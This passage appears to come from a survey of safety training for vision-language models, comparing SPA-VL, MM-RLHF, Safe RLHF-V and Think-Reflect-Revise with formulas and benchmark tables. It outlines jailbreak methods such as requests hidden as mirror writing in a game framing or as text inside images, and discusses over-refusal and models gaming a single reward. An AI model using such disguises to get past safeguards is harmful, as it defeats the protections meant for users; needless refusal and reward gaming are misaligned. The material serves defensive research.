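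### Would written critiques prevent the shortcuts?

There is a reasonable argument that critiques would help. Like VLGuard's refusals, and unlike a bare refusal, a critique can name the harm in a request. It can also tell a model that it has refused a harmless question, which VLGuard can't do because its training doesn't use the model's own answers. If two requests open with the same word and receive opposite comments, that word is no longer a useful clue to whether the model should refuse.

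The best evidence for this comes from Kim and Kim, who varied the safety answers in the training data and kept the requests the same. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, were:

| Safety answers in the training data | Harmful requests answered (two test sets) | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then a reason | 2% and 2% | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 2% and 4% | 44% |
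| Reason alone | 2% and 6% | 71% |
| Reason alone, in generic terms | 3% and 2% | 66% |
| Reason alone, naming what was requested | 4% and 5% | 80% |

Specific reasons helped most, but they slightly reduced safety. Putting a polite greeting before every safety answer nearly cancelled the benefit of leaving out the refusal phrase, even though the greeting has nothing to do with refusing. So a fixed opening seems to encourage shortcuts whatever its wording. This also helps explain VLGuard's results, since its refusals contain good reasons but usually after a stock apology.

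Ding and colleagues' rewritten answers, which include reasoning, are the closest equivalent of this experiment on VLMs. The reasoning made both Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 much more willing to answer in safe situations. Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers in unsafe situations exceeded its error rate in safe ones by 26 points after ordinary VLGuard training, but by only 14 points after training on the rewritten answers. For InternVL2.5, the difference was 24 points in both cases. The reasoning seems to have made the models less cautious overall without clearly making them better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

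There is also reason to doubt that longer explanations solve the problem. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied text-only models that write out their reasoning before answering. After safety training, these models still refused harmless requests that contained sensitive words. They also became less safe when the researchers removed the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message. In one reinforcement-learning run, the dependence on formatting appeared within the first 40 steps, and the dependence on words grew over the next 60.

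DRESS's critiques are weaker than any of these explanations because they are very short, and the safety critiques may be stock phrases. DRESS is also not trained to write them, so Kim and Kim's result, which comes from training a model to produce reasons, may not apply. When DRESS is in use, every request comes with the same praise, so the model still has to decide from the words and the image whether to refuse. It could have learned to use any recurring phrasing in VLSafe's requests as a shortcut for that decision.

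No experiment has settled this, because Chen, Yao and colleagues didn't test DRESS, and Ding and colleagues didn't try changing the opening words. A direct test would train three versions of one VLM, one with score words alone, one with stock critiques and one with critiques that name the specific harm, and then repeat the one-word changes on each. VLGuard has since become a standard point of comparison, including for Intent-Privilege OPSD, a 2026 method that uses written guidance.

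## MM-RLHF and Safe RLHF-V: turning feedback into rewards

Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset like VLGuard shows a model only good answers. In preference training, each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, so the model also learns what to avoid. A choice between two answers carries little information on its own, and two projects from 2025 tried to add more. MM-RLHF has annotators explain their choices in writing, while Safe RLHF-V has annotators choose separately for helpfulness and safety.

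### From comparisons to training

Each comparison has an input $x$ (an image and a question), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The traditional method first trains a reward model $r$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A reward of zero therefore has no particular meaning, which becomes a problem for anyone who wants to set a limit on harm.

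Reinforcement learning, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then trains the VLM on its own answers so that they score higher. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the VLM close to its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without it, the VLM may learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. It starts from the best possible solution to the reinforcement-learning problem:

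$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This reweights the starting model's answers, as conditional training does, but by reward instead of by the chance of praise. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a question. If we solve the equation for $r$ and subtract one answer's reward from the other's, $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the VLM itself:

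$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.49 when the preferred answer becomes ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less. DPO is simpler to run than PPO. But it trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, so the VLM gets no feedback on what it currently writes.

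### SPA-VL, an early example

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, applied both methods to VLM safety. They asked 12 models, including one they had jailbroken, mostly harm-related questions about images. For each question they picked two answers from models with different safety levels, and GPT-4V chose the better one, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they kept only consistent choices.

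The training set has 93,258 pairs, but 30,000 were enough for most of the effect, and that is also the number in a later comparison by Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* These are Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 30,000 pairs:

| Test | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | 20.54% | 0.60% | 0.74% |
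| Attack success, AdvBench | 98.08% | 0.00% | 0.58% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmEval (their own test set) | 44.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Recognising which objects are present (POPE) | 85.85 | 78.59 | 82.81 |
| Visual question answering (VQAv2) | 76.65 | 74.38 | 76.32 |

(Zong and colleagues measured 6.45% on AdvBench for the same untrained model, so these numbers are comparable only with each other.)

DPO lowered scores by seven points on POPE and four on GQA, although it raised scores on two of the eight general tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe general ability as not significantly reduced, which understates the losses.

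Their most useful experiment varied which models the answers came from, using about 10,000 pairs each time. They attacked the trained models with harmful text requests plus a phrase that encourages compliance. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when both answers in every pair came from the three safest models, 61% when both came from the five least safe, and 7% when the pairs came from all 12 models. A model seems to need both safe and unsafe answers to learn the difference, which supports DRESS's decision to keep bad answers in the training data.

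SPA-VL's weakness is that a single choice between answers has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness. A safety classifier rated 11.7% of the preferred answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. Some of these ratings may be classifier errors, but a vivid, detailed answer can also be preferred despite being harmful. Training can also lead to too many refusals. The SPA-VL model that Chen, Yao and colleagues tested refused about 39% of harmless questions in their original wording. Still, Deng and colleagues found that SPA-VL training raised joint success in four of their five groups of tests.

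### MM-RLHF's comments

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out to collect preferences and the reasons for them. They selected about 30,000 questions, 1,999 about safety and the rest about images and video in general. Large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the answers.

More than 50 people spent two months annotating the answers. They scored every answer for helpfulness, for faithfulness to the image, and for ethics, which includes safety and privacy, and gave a short reason for each score. They then ranked all the answers to a question and explained the ranking. If all the answers were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, an annotator created a worse one by adding an error. The rankings yielded more than 120,000 pairs.

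These annotators could see the images, unlike GPT-4, which annotated DRESS's answers from captions. Their comments were accurate but too brief to help much if used directly for training, so GPT-4o expanded each one, under instructions to add detail and fluency but no new judgements. In DRESS, GPT-4 did the opposite, shortening its own reasons to at most seven words.

### A reward model that writes before it scores

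The reward model in MM-RLHF, built from the open VLM LLaVA-OneVision-7B, first writes a critique $c$ and then scores the answer in the light of it. Two losses train it together. The critique loss is the ordinary one for predicting text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, y)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the next piece of the expanded human comment and $c_{<t}$ is everything before it. The scoring loss is the usual comparison, except that each score also depends on a critique:

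$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big)\right]$$

During training, the critiques in this second formula are the expanded human comments, because the model's own early critiques would be too unreliable to score from. After training, the model has to use its own critiques.

DRESS gives the VLM a comment as input and trains it to produce an answer. MM-RLHF instead trains a separate judge model, which never answers users, to write the comment. Keeping the two models separate may avoid the problem Luo and colleagues had when they trained a text model to predict comments on its own answers and its maths accuracy collapsed.

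Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared several judges on 170 held-out pairs to test whether the critiques helped. The table also shows the share of questions for which each judge ordered every pair correctly, which is a stricter measure.

| Judge | Pairs correct | Questions fully correct | Safety pairs correct | Safety questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% | 72% | 33% |
| Trained to score only | 75% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
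| Trained with the short human comments | 79% | 57% | 69% | 17% |
| Trained with expanded comments | 85% | 67% | 66% | 17% |
| The same, given the human comment when scoring | 93% | 87% | 69% | 17% |

Overall, writing a critique raised accuracy on pairs by ten points. The gain came mainly from video and from questions with long answers, where accuracy rose from 70% to 100%. On questions with short answers, accuracy fell from 79% to 71%.

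The stricter measure probably exaggerates the benefit. The paper gives the score-only model 50% overall, but its breakdown by question type works out to 57%. The other judges' overall figures match their breakdowns. If the breakdown is right, the short comments added nothing on this measure and the expanded ones added 11 points instead of 17. The percentages fit a test with only 46 questions, so 11 points would be five questions.

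Critiques didn't help at all on safety. The drop from 33% to 17% means little, since it looks like one question out of six. In the last row, the judge was given a comment by the people who made the ranking, which comes close to giving it the answer. It then got nearly everything right on the other types of question, but on safety pairs it did no better than the model that had never seen a critique. Better critiques would therefore not have fixed its safety scores. One possible reason is that strong models mostly refuse harmful requests, and comments on two reasonable refusals are too alike for the judge to tell which refusal is better.

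The judge also did less well on questions from outside MM-RLHF. On an existing benchmark for reward models, it averaged 50%, up from 36% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, while GPT-4o scored 62%.

### What reaches the VLM

The VLM never reads these critiques. Zhang, Yu and colleagues train it with a version of DPO, on pairs that people have ranked, and use the reward model only to decide how much each pair should count. If $\delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, they replace the fixed $\beta$ with

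$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

With the paper's settings ($\beta_{\text{ori}} = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$), $\beta$ is 0.100 for a pair with equal scores, 0.120 for a difference of one point, and 0.143 for four points, and it never exceeds 0.150. Early in training, the size of each update is proportional to $\beta$, so a critique can increase a pair's weight by up to 50%. It has no other influence on the VLM.

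Turning written feedback into a score loses much of the information in it. Suppose someone sends a photo of a cleaning cupboard and asks how to clean a bath. One answer gives good steps but suggests combining two products that are dangerous together, and another refuses to help. An annotator could write "good, but the third step is dangerous" about the first answer and "safe, but there was no reason to refuse" about the second. Both might deserve two points out of five, so the scores would not show that the answers need opposite corrections.

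Even when the scores differ, training lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including its good steps, because the score doesn't identify the third step as the faulty one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods make little use of the separate scores and written reasons in their dataset. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) warns more generally that a model can learn to game a single reward and that one number may miss much of what makes an answer good.

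MM-RLHF also tried using reward models to choose the pairs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote eight answers to each question, and various reward models ranked them for DPO. A better reward model helped slightly, but the results stayed far below those from the human-ranked pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair to the reward models, since the human-ranked answers came from much stronger VLMs and so were better examples to learn from.

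### MM-RLHF's safety and helpfulness

The main results are for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about harmless images answered (VLGuard) | 60.4% | 10.6% |
| Requests about harmful images answered (VLGuard) | 80.1% | 24.2% |
| Jailbreaks combining image and text that succeeded | 41.2% | 8.3% |
| Harmful text inside an image that succeeded | 5.8% | 0.0% |
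| Cross-modal jailbreaks that succeeded (18 items) | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Altered images described as the attacker intended | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| Dangerous items and risks identified | 82.0% | 76.0% |

The average of the first six rows fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. About two thirds of that fall comes from the two VLGuard tests, and VLGuard also supplied much of the safety training data, so the average partly measures performance on familiar material, as VLSafe did for DRESS. The drop in jailbreaks that combine image and text is better evidence of wider resistance. Results were mixed on images with computed pixel changes, even though the training data included such images. In one test, the model described what the attacker intended slightly more often than before. In a second test, where the changes aim only to hide what the picture shows, it described the original content correctly 70.0% of the time,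 up from 66.5%. Both tests check whether the model misdescribes a picture, not whether it gives harmful help.

After plain SFT on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fewer than 1% of harmful requests of these two kinds. MM-RLHF's rate is higher, at 24.2%, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the starting models differ and only about 7% of MM-RLHF's questions concern safety.

The VLM became safer without losing ordinary ability on most tests. Its scores rose from 90.7 to 97.9 for conversation about everyday images, from 62.3 to 69.3 for reading text in images, and from 61.8 to 62.6 on MMStar. Its score on a set of demanding real-world images fell from 48.4 to 47.0. Zhang, Yu and colleagues list no test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal could have increased without affecting any of these scores.

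The results also don't show what the critiques contributed to safety, because the safety table has no model trained with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Most of the improvement probably came from the human rankings, since the range of $\beta$ is so narrow.

### BeaverTails-V: two verdicts on every pair

Scoring helpfulness and harmfulness separately would distinguish the two answers about the bath. The first would be fairly helpful but harmful, and the second unhelpful but harmless. Safe RLHF-V is based on this idea, and Ji and colleagues built the BeaverTails-V dataset for it.

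The researchers sorted harm into nine main categories and 20 narrower ones, ranging from animal abuse to academic fraud, and searched the web for images to fit each. An open VLM wrote eight prompts per image, and other VLMs answered them. For each of about 32,000 prompts, the researchers picked one answer at random and paired it with the answer whose wording differed most. Because the models rarely wrote concise refusals, the researchers also added concise refusals from another model, at a rate of 4%.

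The helpfulness and safety verdicts on a pair can point in opposite directions. Harmful answers also have a severity label of minor, moderate or severe. (The paper's title promises human feedback, but it defends GPT-4o's reliability as an annotator at the point where it describes these verdicts, so GPT-4o probably made many of them.)

The safety scale runs from −3 to 3 and gives a bare refusal at most a neutral score. Higher scores require an explanation of the danger or advice on what to do instead. The scale therefore discourages curt refusals, which DRESS's yes-or-no question about harm does not.

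The images also seem to matter more in BeaverTails-V than in earlier datasets. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the prompts without the image and 27.6% with it, compared with 4.0% and 10.8% for SPA-VL. Some of the increase may come from adding any image, whatever it shows. A blank image was enough to weaken LLaVA-1.5's refusals, and Ji and colleagues didn't repeat their test with one.

### A reward and a cost

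Ji and colleagues train a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness verdicts with the standard loss. A second model, the cost model $C$, learns from the safety verdicts. Write $y_h$ for the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_s$ for the safer one, and let each label, $s_h$ or $s_s$, be +1 if that answer is harmful in itself and −1 if it isn't. The cost model's loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(y_h, x) - C(y_s, x)\big)\right] - k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(y_h, x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_s\, C(y_s, x)\big)\right]$$

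The first part ranks the two answers. The second part pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. If both answers are harmful, costs of 3 and 1 would satisfy both parts, but costs of 1 and −1 would satisfy only the first.

Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model ordered 82.2% of test pairs correctly, while the cost model ordered 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, they reached 86.3% and 80.4%. The cost model trained on 30,000 pairs also gave 89.7% of answers a score with the correct sign.

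The goal is to maximise helpfulness while keeping every answer within the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y, x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y, x) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } x, y$$

No training method can check every possible answer, so Ji and colleagues solve an easier problem:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right]$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the VLM's answers, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. Limiting the average cost instead of the cost of every answer gives a much weaker guarantee, because a few seriously harmful answers can pass if many very safe ones balance them.

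### How the multiplier moves

The multiplier changes during training according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{proj}_{[0,\, \nu_{\max}]}\left[\lambda + \alpha\,\big(J_C(\theta) - b\big)\right]$$

where $b$ is the permitted average cost, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a cap $\nu_{\max}$. If answers are too harmful on average, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty for harm grows. If they are safer than necessary, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

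For example, suppose the VLM can respond to a harmful request in three ways. Complying has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, explaining the danger and offering a safe alternative has a reward of 2 and a cost of −0.5, and a bare refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Training favours the response with the highest $R - \lambda C$. In this example, $\alpha = 1$, $b = 0$ and the cap is 1.

| Update | Average cost | New $\lambda$ | Comply | Safe alternative | Bare refusal |
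|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.2 | **2.6** | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | **2.35** | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 (capped from 1.1) | 1.0 | **2.5** | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | **2.45** | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | **2.3** | 0.6 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | **2.6** | 2.1 | 0.2 |

At first, complying scores highest. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.4, the safe alternative scores highest, and the VLM gradually shifts towards it. The average cost then drops below the limit, and $\lambda$ falls until complying scores highest again. If the VLM begins to drift back, the cost rises and so does $\lambda$.

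The bare refusal would win only if $\lambda$ were above 4. A very high multiplier can therefore cause over-refusal, which the cap prevents in this example. Ji and colleagues introduced the cap for a different reason, to keep training from collapsing.

Their own training run looked similar at first. The multiplier rose quickly to its cap and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then fluctuated while the cost was near the limit. It finally fell to zero, and the cost stayed low. Presumably the VLM had learned to give answers that earned a high reward without being harmful, so the penalty was no longer necessary.

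Safe RLHF-V also tested a fixed $\lambda$ on Qwen2-VL-7B. The results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When $\lambda$ could change during training, the model beat its original version in about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value.

### Results on both measures

GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. Each cell shows the number for safety first, then the one for helpfulness.

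| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 57.9% / 77.0% | 68.9% / 72.0% | 58.0% / 63.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 72.0% / 77.4% | 78.0% / 57.8% | 70.5% / 70.4% |
| SPA-VL | 62.0% / 61.3% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 68.4% / 67.9% |
| VLGuard | 85.2% / 79.3% | 78.0% / 87.3% | 83.2% / 72.2% |
| VLSBench | 61.1% / 81.4% | 60.5% / 85.0% | 53.4% / 62.2% |

Every model improved in both safety and helpfulness on every set, though some of the safety gains are small. The paper's headline figures are improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, but the safety figure doesn't mean that the model gave a third fewer harmful answers. The helpfulness figure matches the relative gain over 50% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's average win rate, which was 67.1%, and the same calculation for safety gives a result close to the reported figure.

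Training on only helpfulness or only safety verdicts shows why Safe RLHF-V uses the limit. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on BeaverTails-V, DPO on helpfulness alone reduced the safety win rate to 23.5%. PPO on safety alone raised it to 95.7%, compared with 57.9% for Safe RLHF-V. But on VLGuard, the safety-only model won 58.5% of the helpfulness comparisons, while Safe RLHF-V won 79.3%. Safe RLHF-V gives up much of the available safety gain in exchange for more helpful answers.

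In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. The original model refuses in one sentence, while the trained model, as intended, explains why manipulation is unethical and suggests honest ways to influence people.

However, the helpfulness scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o, the judge, was told to ignore safety when rating helpfulness, so a detailed harmful answer could score well. The separate win rates for safety and helpfulness also don't show how often the same answer won on both. A win on safety means only that GPT-4o rated an answer less harmful than the original, so the answer could still be unsafe. Ji and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data into the training to preserve general ability, but they report no general benchmark such as MMMU and no test designed to detect over-refusal.

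### A richer judgement or an explicit limit

MM-RLHF improves the judgement of each answer, but it merges helpfulness, accuracy and ethics into one ranking, so how much helpfulness the VLM should give up for safety depends on how annotators happened to weigh them. Safe RLHF-V uses cruder judgements, two numbers with no explanation, but a developer can see the trade-off and adjust it by changing the limit $b$.

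The explicit limit is the more promising of the two for reducing over-refusal. Once an answer is within the limit, making it safer adds less and less to the objective as $\lambda$ falls, while a needless refusal loses reward. This works only if the cost model correctly classifies harmless requests as harmless. If it assigns a positive cost to any answer that mentions knives, the limit itself will push the VLM towards refusing.

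Ji and colleagues included MM-RLHF's method among their comparisons, training one version on helpfulness verdicts and another on safety verdicts. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version trained on helpfulness won only 38.2% of safety comparisons on BeaverTails-V. The version trained on safety won 70.3% of safety comparisons on SPA-VL, ahead of Safe RLHF-V's 62.0%, but only 36.9% of helpfulness comparisons on VLGuard. MM-RLHF's own rankings take all three qualities into account, so these results don't test the method as designed. They do suggest that better weighting of pairs can't make up for leaving out one kind of verdict.

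The two ideas could be combined by having a cost model write a critique of the harm in an answer before scoring it. The safety pairs in MM-RLHF give little reason to expect much benefit from this, but there were very few of them. The VLM would also still receive only the score, not the text of the critique.

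## Think-Reflect-Revise: a model that criticises its own draft

DRESS and MM-RLHF use written comments from outside the VLM, and only during training. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (TRR; Weng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a VLM to write its own comments every time it answers. The model drafts an answer, checks the draft for safety problems and writes a revised answer, which is the only part the user sees. Across five safety tests, TRR raised the average safe rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, from 42.8% to 87.7%.

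### Harm that is easier to see in the draft

A jailbreak can disguise a harmful request so well that the model doesn't recognise it. But to answer, the model has to work out what the request is, and its answer will then be openly harmful. TRR tries to catch the harm in that answer.

The main example is MML-Mirror, an attack that hides a harmful request as mirror writing in an image and presents it as part of a video game. SafeWork-R1-7B, a VLM trained extensively to reason about safety before answering, gave safe answers to only 12.5% of these inputs. Weng and colleagues explain that such models often treat the disguised request as harmless and then ignore the harm in their own output.

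Other VLMs that reason before answering have a similar problem. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li et al., 2025) judged the reasoning and the final answers of five such models separately on FigStep. In 29% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning was safe but the answer was not, which a check before the answer can't catch.

In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, the disguised request is for help counterfeiting money, and the trained model's draft starts to explain how. The reflection points out that the draft contains instructions the policy forbids. The revised answer declines and suggests that the game focus on the villain's motives and the consequences instead. The reflection also recommends telling the user that the content is fictional, which would not make the instructions any less usable.

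### Written policies and 5,000 examples

Weng and colleagues wanted the model to check its drafts against explicit rules, because a model that reflects without rules often just confirms its first answer. They used the 20 harm categories of BeaverTails-V, the dataset built for Safe RLHF-V, and had GPT-5 write a policy for each. GPT-5 updated each policy as it went through 20 sample requests from the category, and people then reviewed the result. Each policy sets out what the model must not write, what it may write and how it should refuse. For example, the policy on false information forbids helping to spread a conspiracy theory but allows a neutral account of it. If the user's purpose is unclear, the model should ask.

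The training set, called ReSafe, has 5,000 examples. The safety requests come from BeaverTails-V, and the ordinary questions, on science, maths and general topics, come from another dataset. (The paper gives the split as 3,000 safety and 2,000 ordinary examples in one place and the reverse in another.) Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model from the same family, wrote all the answers:

1. It reasoned about the image and the request, then wrote a first answer.
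2. It received the request again, with its first answer and the policy for that category, and wrote a reflection and a revised answer.
3. If the revised answer was still unsafe, it repeated step 2, up to five times. Weng and colleagues discarded the example if every attempt failed.

Ordinary questions went through the same steps without a policy, and the revised answer had to be correct instead of safe.

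The policy text appears only in the prompt for step 2. The finished model's instructions describe the output format but contain no policy, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the rules from the reflections in its training data. A developer who wanted to change a rule would probably have to retrain the model.

### Training on the whole sequence

The first training stage is SFT on ReSafe, with the loss

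$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(t \oplus a_1 \oplus r \oplus a_2 \mid x\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the image and request, $t$ the reasoning, $a_1$ the draft, $r$ the reflection and $a_2$ the revised answer. The symbol $\oplus$ joins them into one text. All four parts count towards the loss, whereas in DRESS only the answers did. TRR therefore teaches the model to write criticism as well as to use it.

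It also teaches the model to write the drafts, including any harmful ones. Unlike DRESS's data, ReSafe has nothing before a harmful draft to mark it as bad, and the correction comes only afterwards. Weng and colleagues don't report how many ReSafe drafts were harmful. They could have left those drafts out of the loss while keeping them in the sequence for the model to criticise, but they don't report trying this.

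### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

The second stage uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO, the older method, needs an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect for a request, so that training can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the extra model. The VLM answers the same request $G$ times, and each answer's reward $R_j$ is compared with the rest of the group:

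$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The result, $A_j$, is called the advantage. Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\, A_j,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_j\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the text under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable. The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1, which keeps any single update small.

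For a safety request, the reward is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 0.3\, S(a_1) + 1.0\, S(a_2)$$

where a separate reward model sets $S$ to 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The revision counts for more because it is what the user sees. The invented example below has eight attempts at one harmful request, first early in training and then later. (There is also a reward for using the right format, which cancels out here if all eight attempts earn it.)

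| Draft | Revision | Reward | Attempts, early | Advantage, early | Attempts, later | Advantage, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | 3 | −1.27 | 0 | – |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.0 | 4 | +0.65 | 5 | −0.77 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.3 | 1 | +1.22 | 3 | +1.29 |

Early on, training rewards the model for repairing an unsafe draft. Once every revision is safe, rewards differ only because of the drafts, and dividing by a small $\sigma$ turns a reward difference of 0.3 into a full-sized advantage. Training then discourages unsafe drafts even when the model has corrected them. If all eight attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that request.

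None of these rewards depends on the quality of the reflection. A reflection that gives the wrong reason gets the same reward as an accurate one if the revision is safe. *SafeGRPO*, a paper on another training method for VLMs, describes the lack of a verifiable signal for safe reasoning as a general limitation of GRPO.

For an ordinary question, the model earns 0.3 for a correct draft, 1.0 for a correct revision and another 1.0 if the revision is helpful. A bare refusal earns zero, which is meant to prevent over-refusal. This stage lasted only 40 steps and used a mixture of safety and ordinary data prepared for SafeWork-R1.

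### Two datasets that put the reasoning first

Weng and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on two datasets that teach a model to reason about safety before it answers, but not to check its answer afterwards. Lou and colleagues built the first, TiS, by giving image captions and safety guidelines to DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, and having it write out its reasoning on requests from VLGuard and SPA-VL. The second, *MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), contains reasoning that connects details of the image to a rule in a written policy. MSR-Align is the closer comparison because it also draws on BeaverTails-V.

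These are the safe rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Test | Before | TiS | MSR-Align | TRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe depending on the situation (MSSBench) | 51.7% | 51.9% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| Harmless parts, harmful together (SIUO) | 30.8% | 37.8% | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Harmful phrase moved into the image (MM-SafetyBench) | 50.1% | 85.8% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Harmful text inside the image (FigStep) | 75.0% | 76.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
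| Mirror writing (MML-Mirror) | 6.5% | 28.8% | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| Average | 42.8% | 56.2% | 77.1% | 87.7% |

Most of TRR's lead over MSR-Align comes from MML-Mirror. Without that test, TRR would average 85.4% and MSR-Align 83.0%. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, TRR averaged 83.2% and MSR-Align 78.3%, but without MML-Mirror both would average about 84%.

This pattern fits the idea behind TRR. Checking the draft helps most when the harm is disguised in the request but visible in the answer. In FigStep, the model can read the harmful text in the image, so thinking before answering is enough. MSSBench is difficult because the draft looks as harmless as the request. For example, advice on how to practise running reads the same whether the photo shows a walkway or the edge of a cliff.

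Neither ReSafe nor the safety data for reinforcement learning appears to contain mirrored requests, so the 97.0% is better evidence of wider resistance than the DRESS score on VLSafe, which came from the same source as DRESS's training data. However, Weng and colleagues don't say what judged the answers. If it was the reward model from training, TRR had an advantage over the other two datasets.

TiS looks weaker here than in Lou and colleagues' own tests, where it cut the success rate of FigStep attacks from 72.2% to 15.8% on R1-Onevision, a VLM already trained to reason at length. A version trained on the same answers without the reasoning did nearly as well, at 20.8%. On MM-SafetyBench, the version without reasoning was safer (16.4% against 21.8%), because more reasoning sometimes led the model to treat a harmful request as neutral. For another VLM, LLaVA-CoT, reasoning helped much more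 on FigStep, cutting the success rate from 28.6% to 12.2%. Most of the safety gain in these tests came from training on good answers, and the written reasoning added a smaller and less consistent amount.

### How much the revision adds

Training on examples of reflection can improve a model's first drafts without making it any better at correcting them. To check for this, Weng and colleagues judged drafts and revisions separately on MML-Mirror. Only 6.5% of the untrained model's responses were safe. After training, fewer than 40% of the drafts were safe, compared with over 90% of the revisions. The drafts improved, but more than half of the total gain came from revision.

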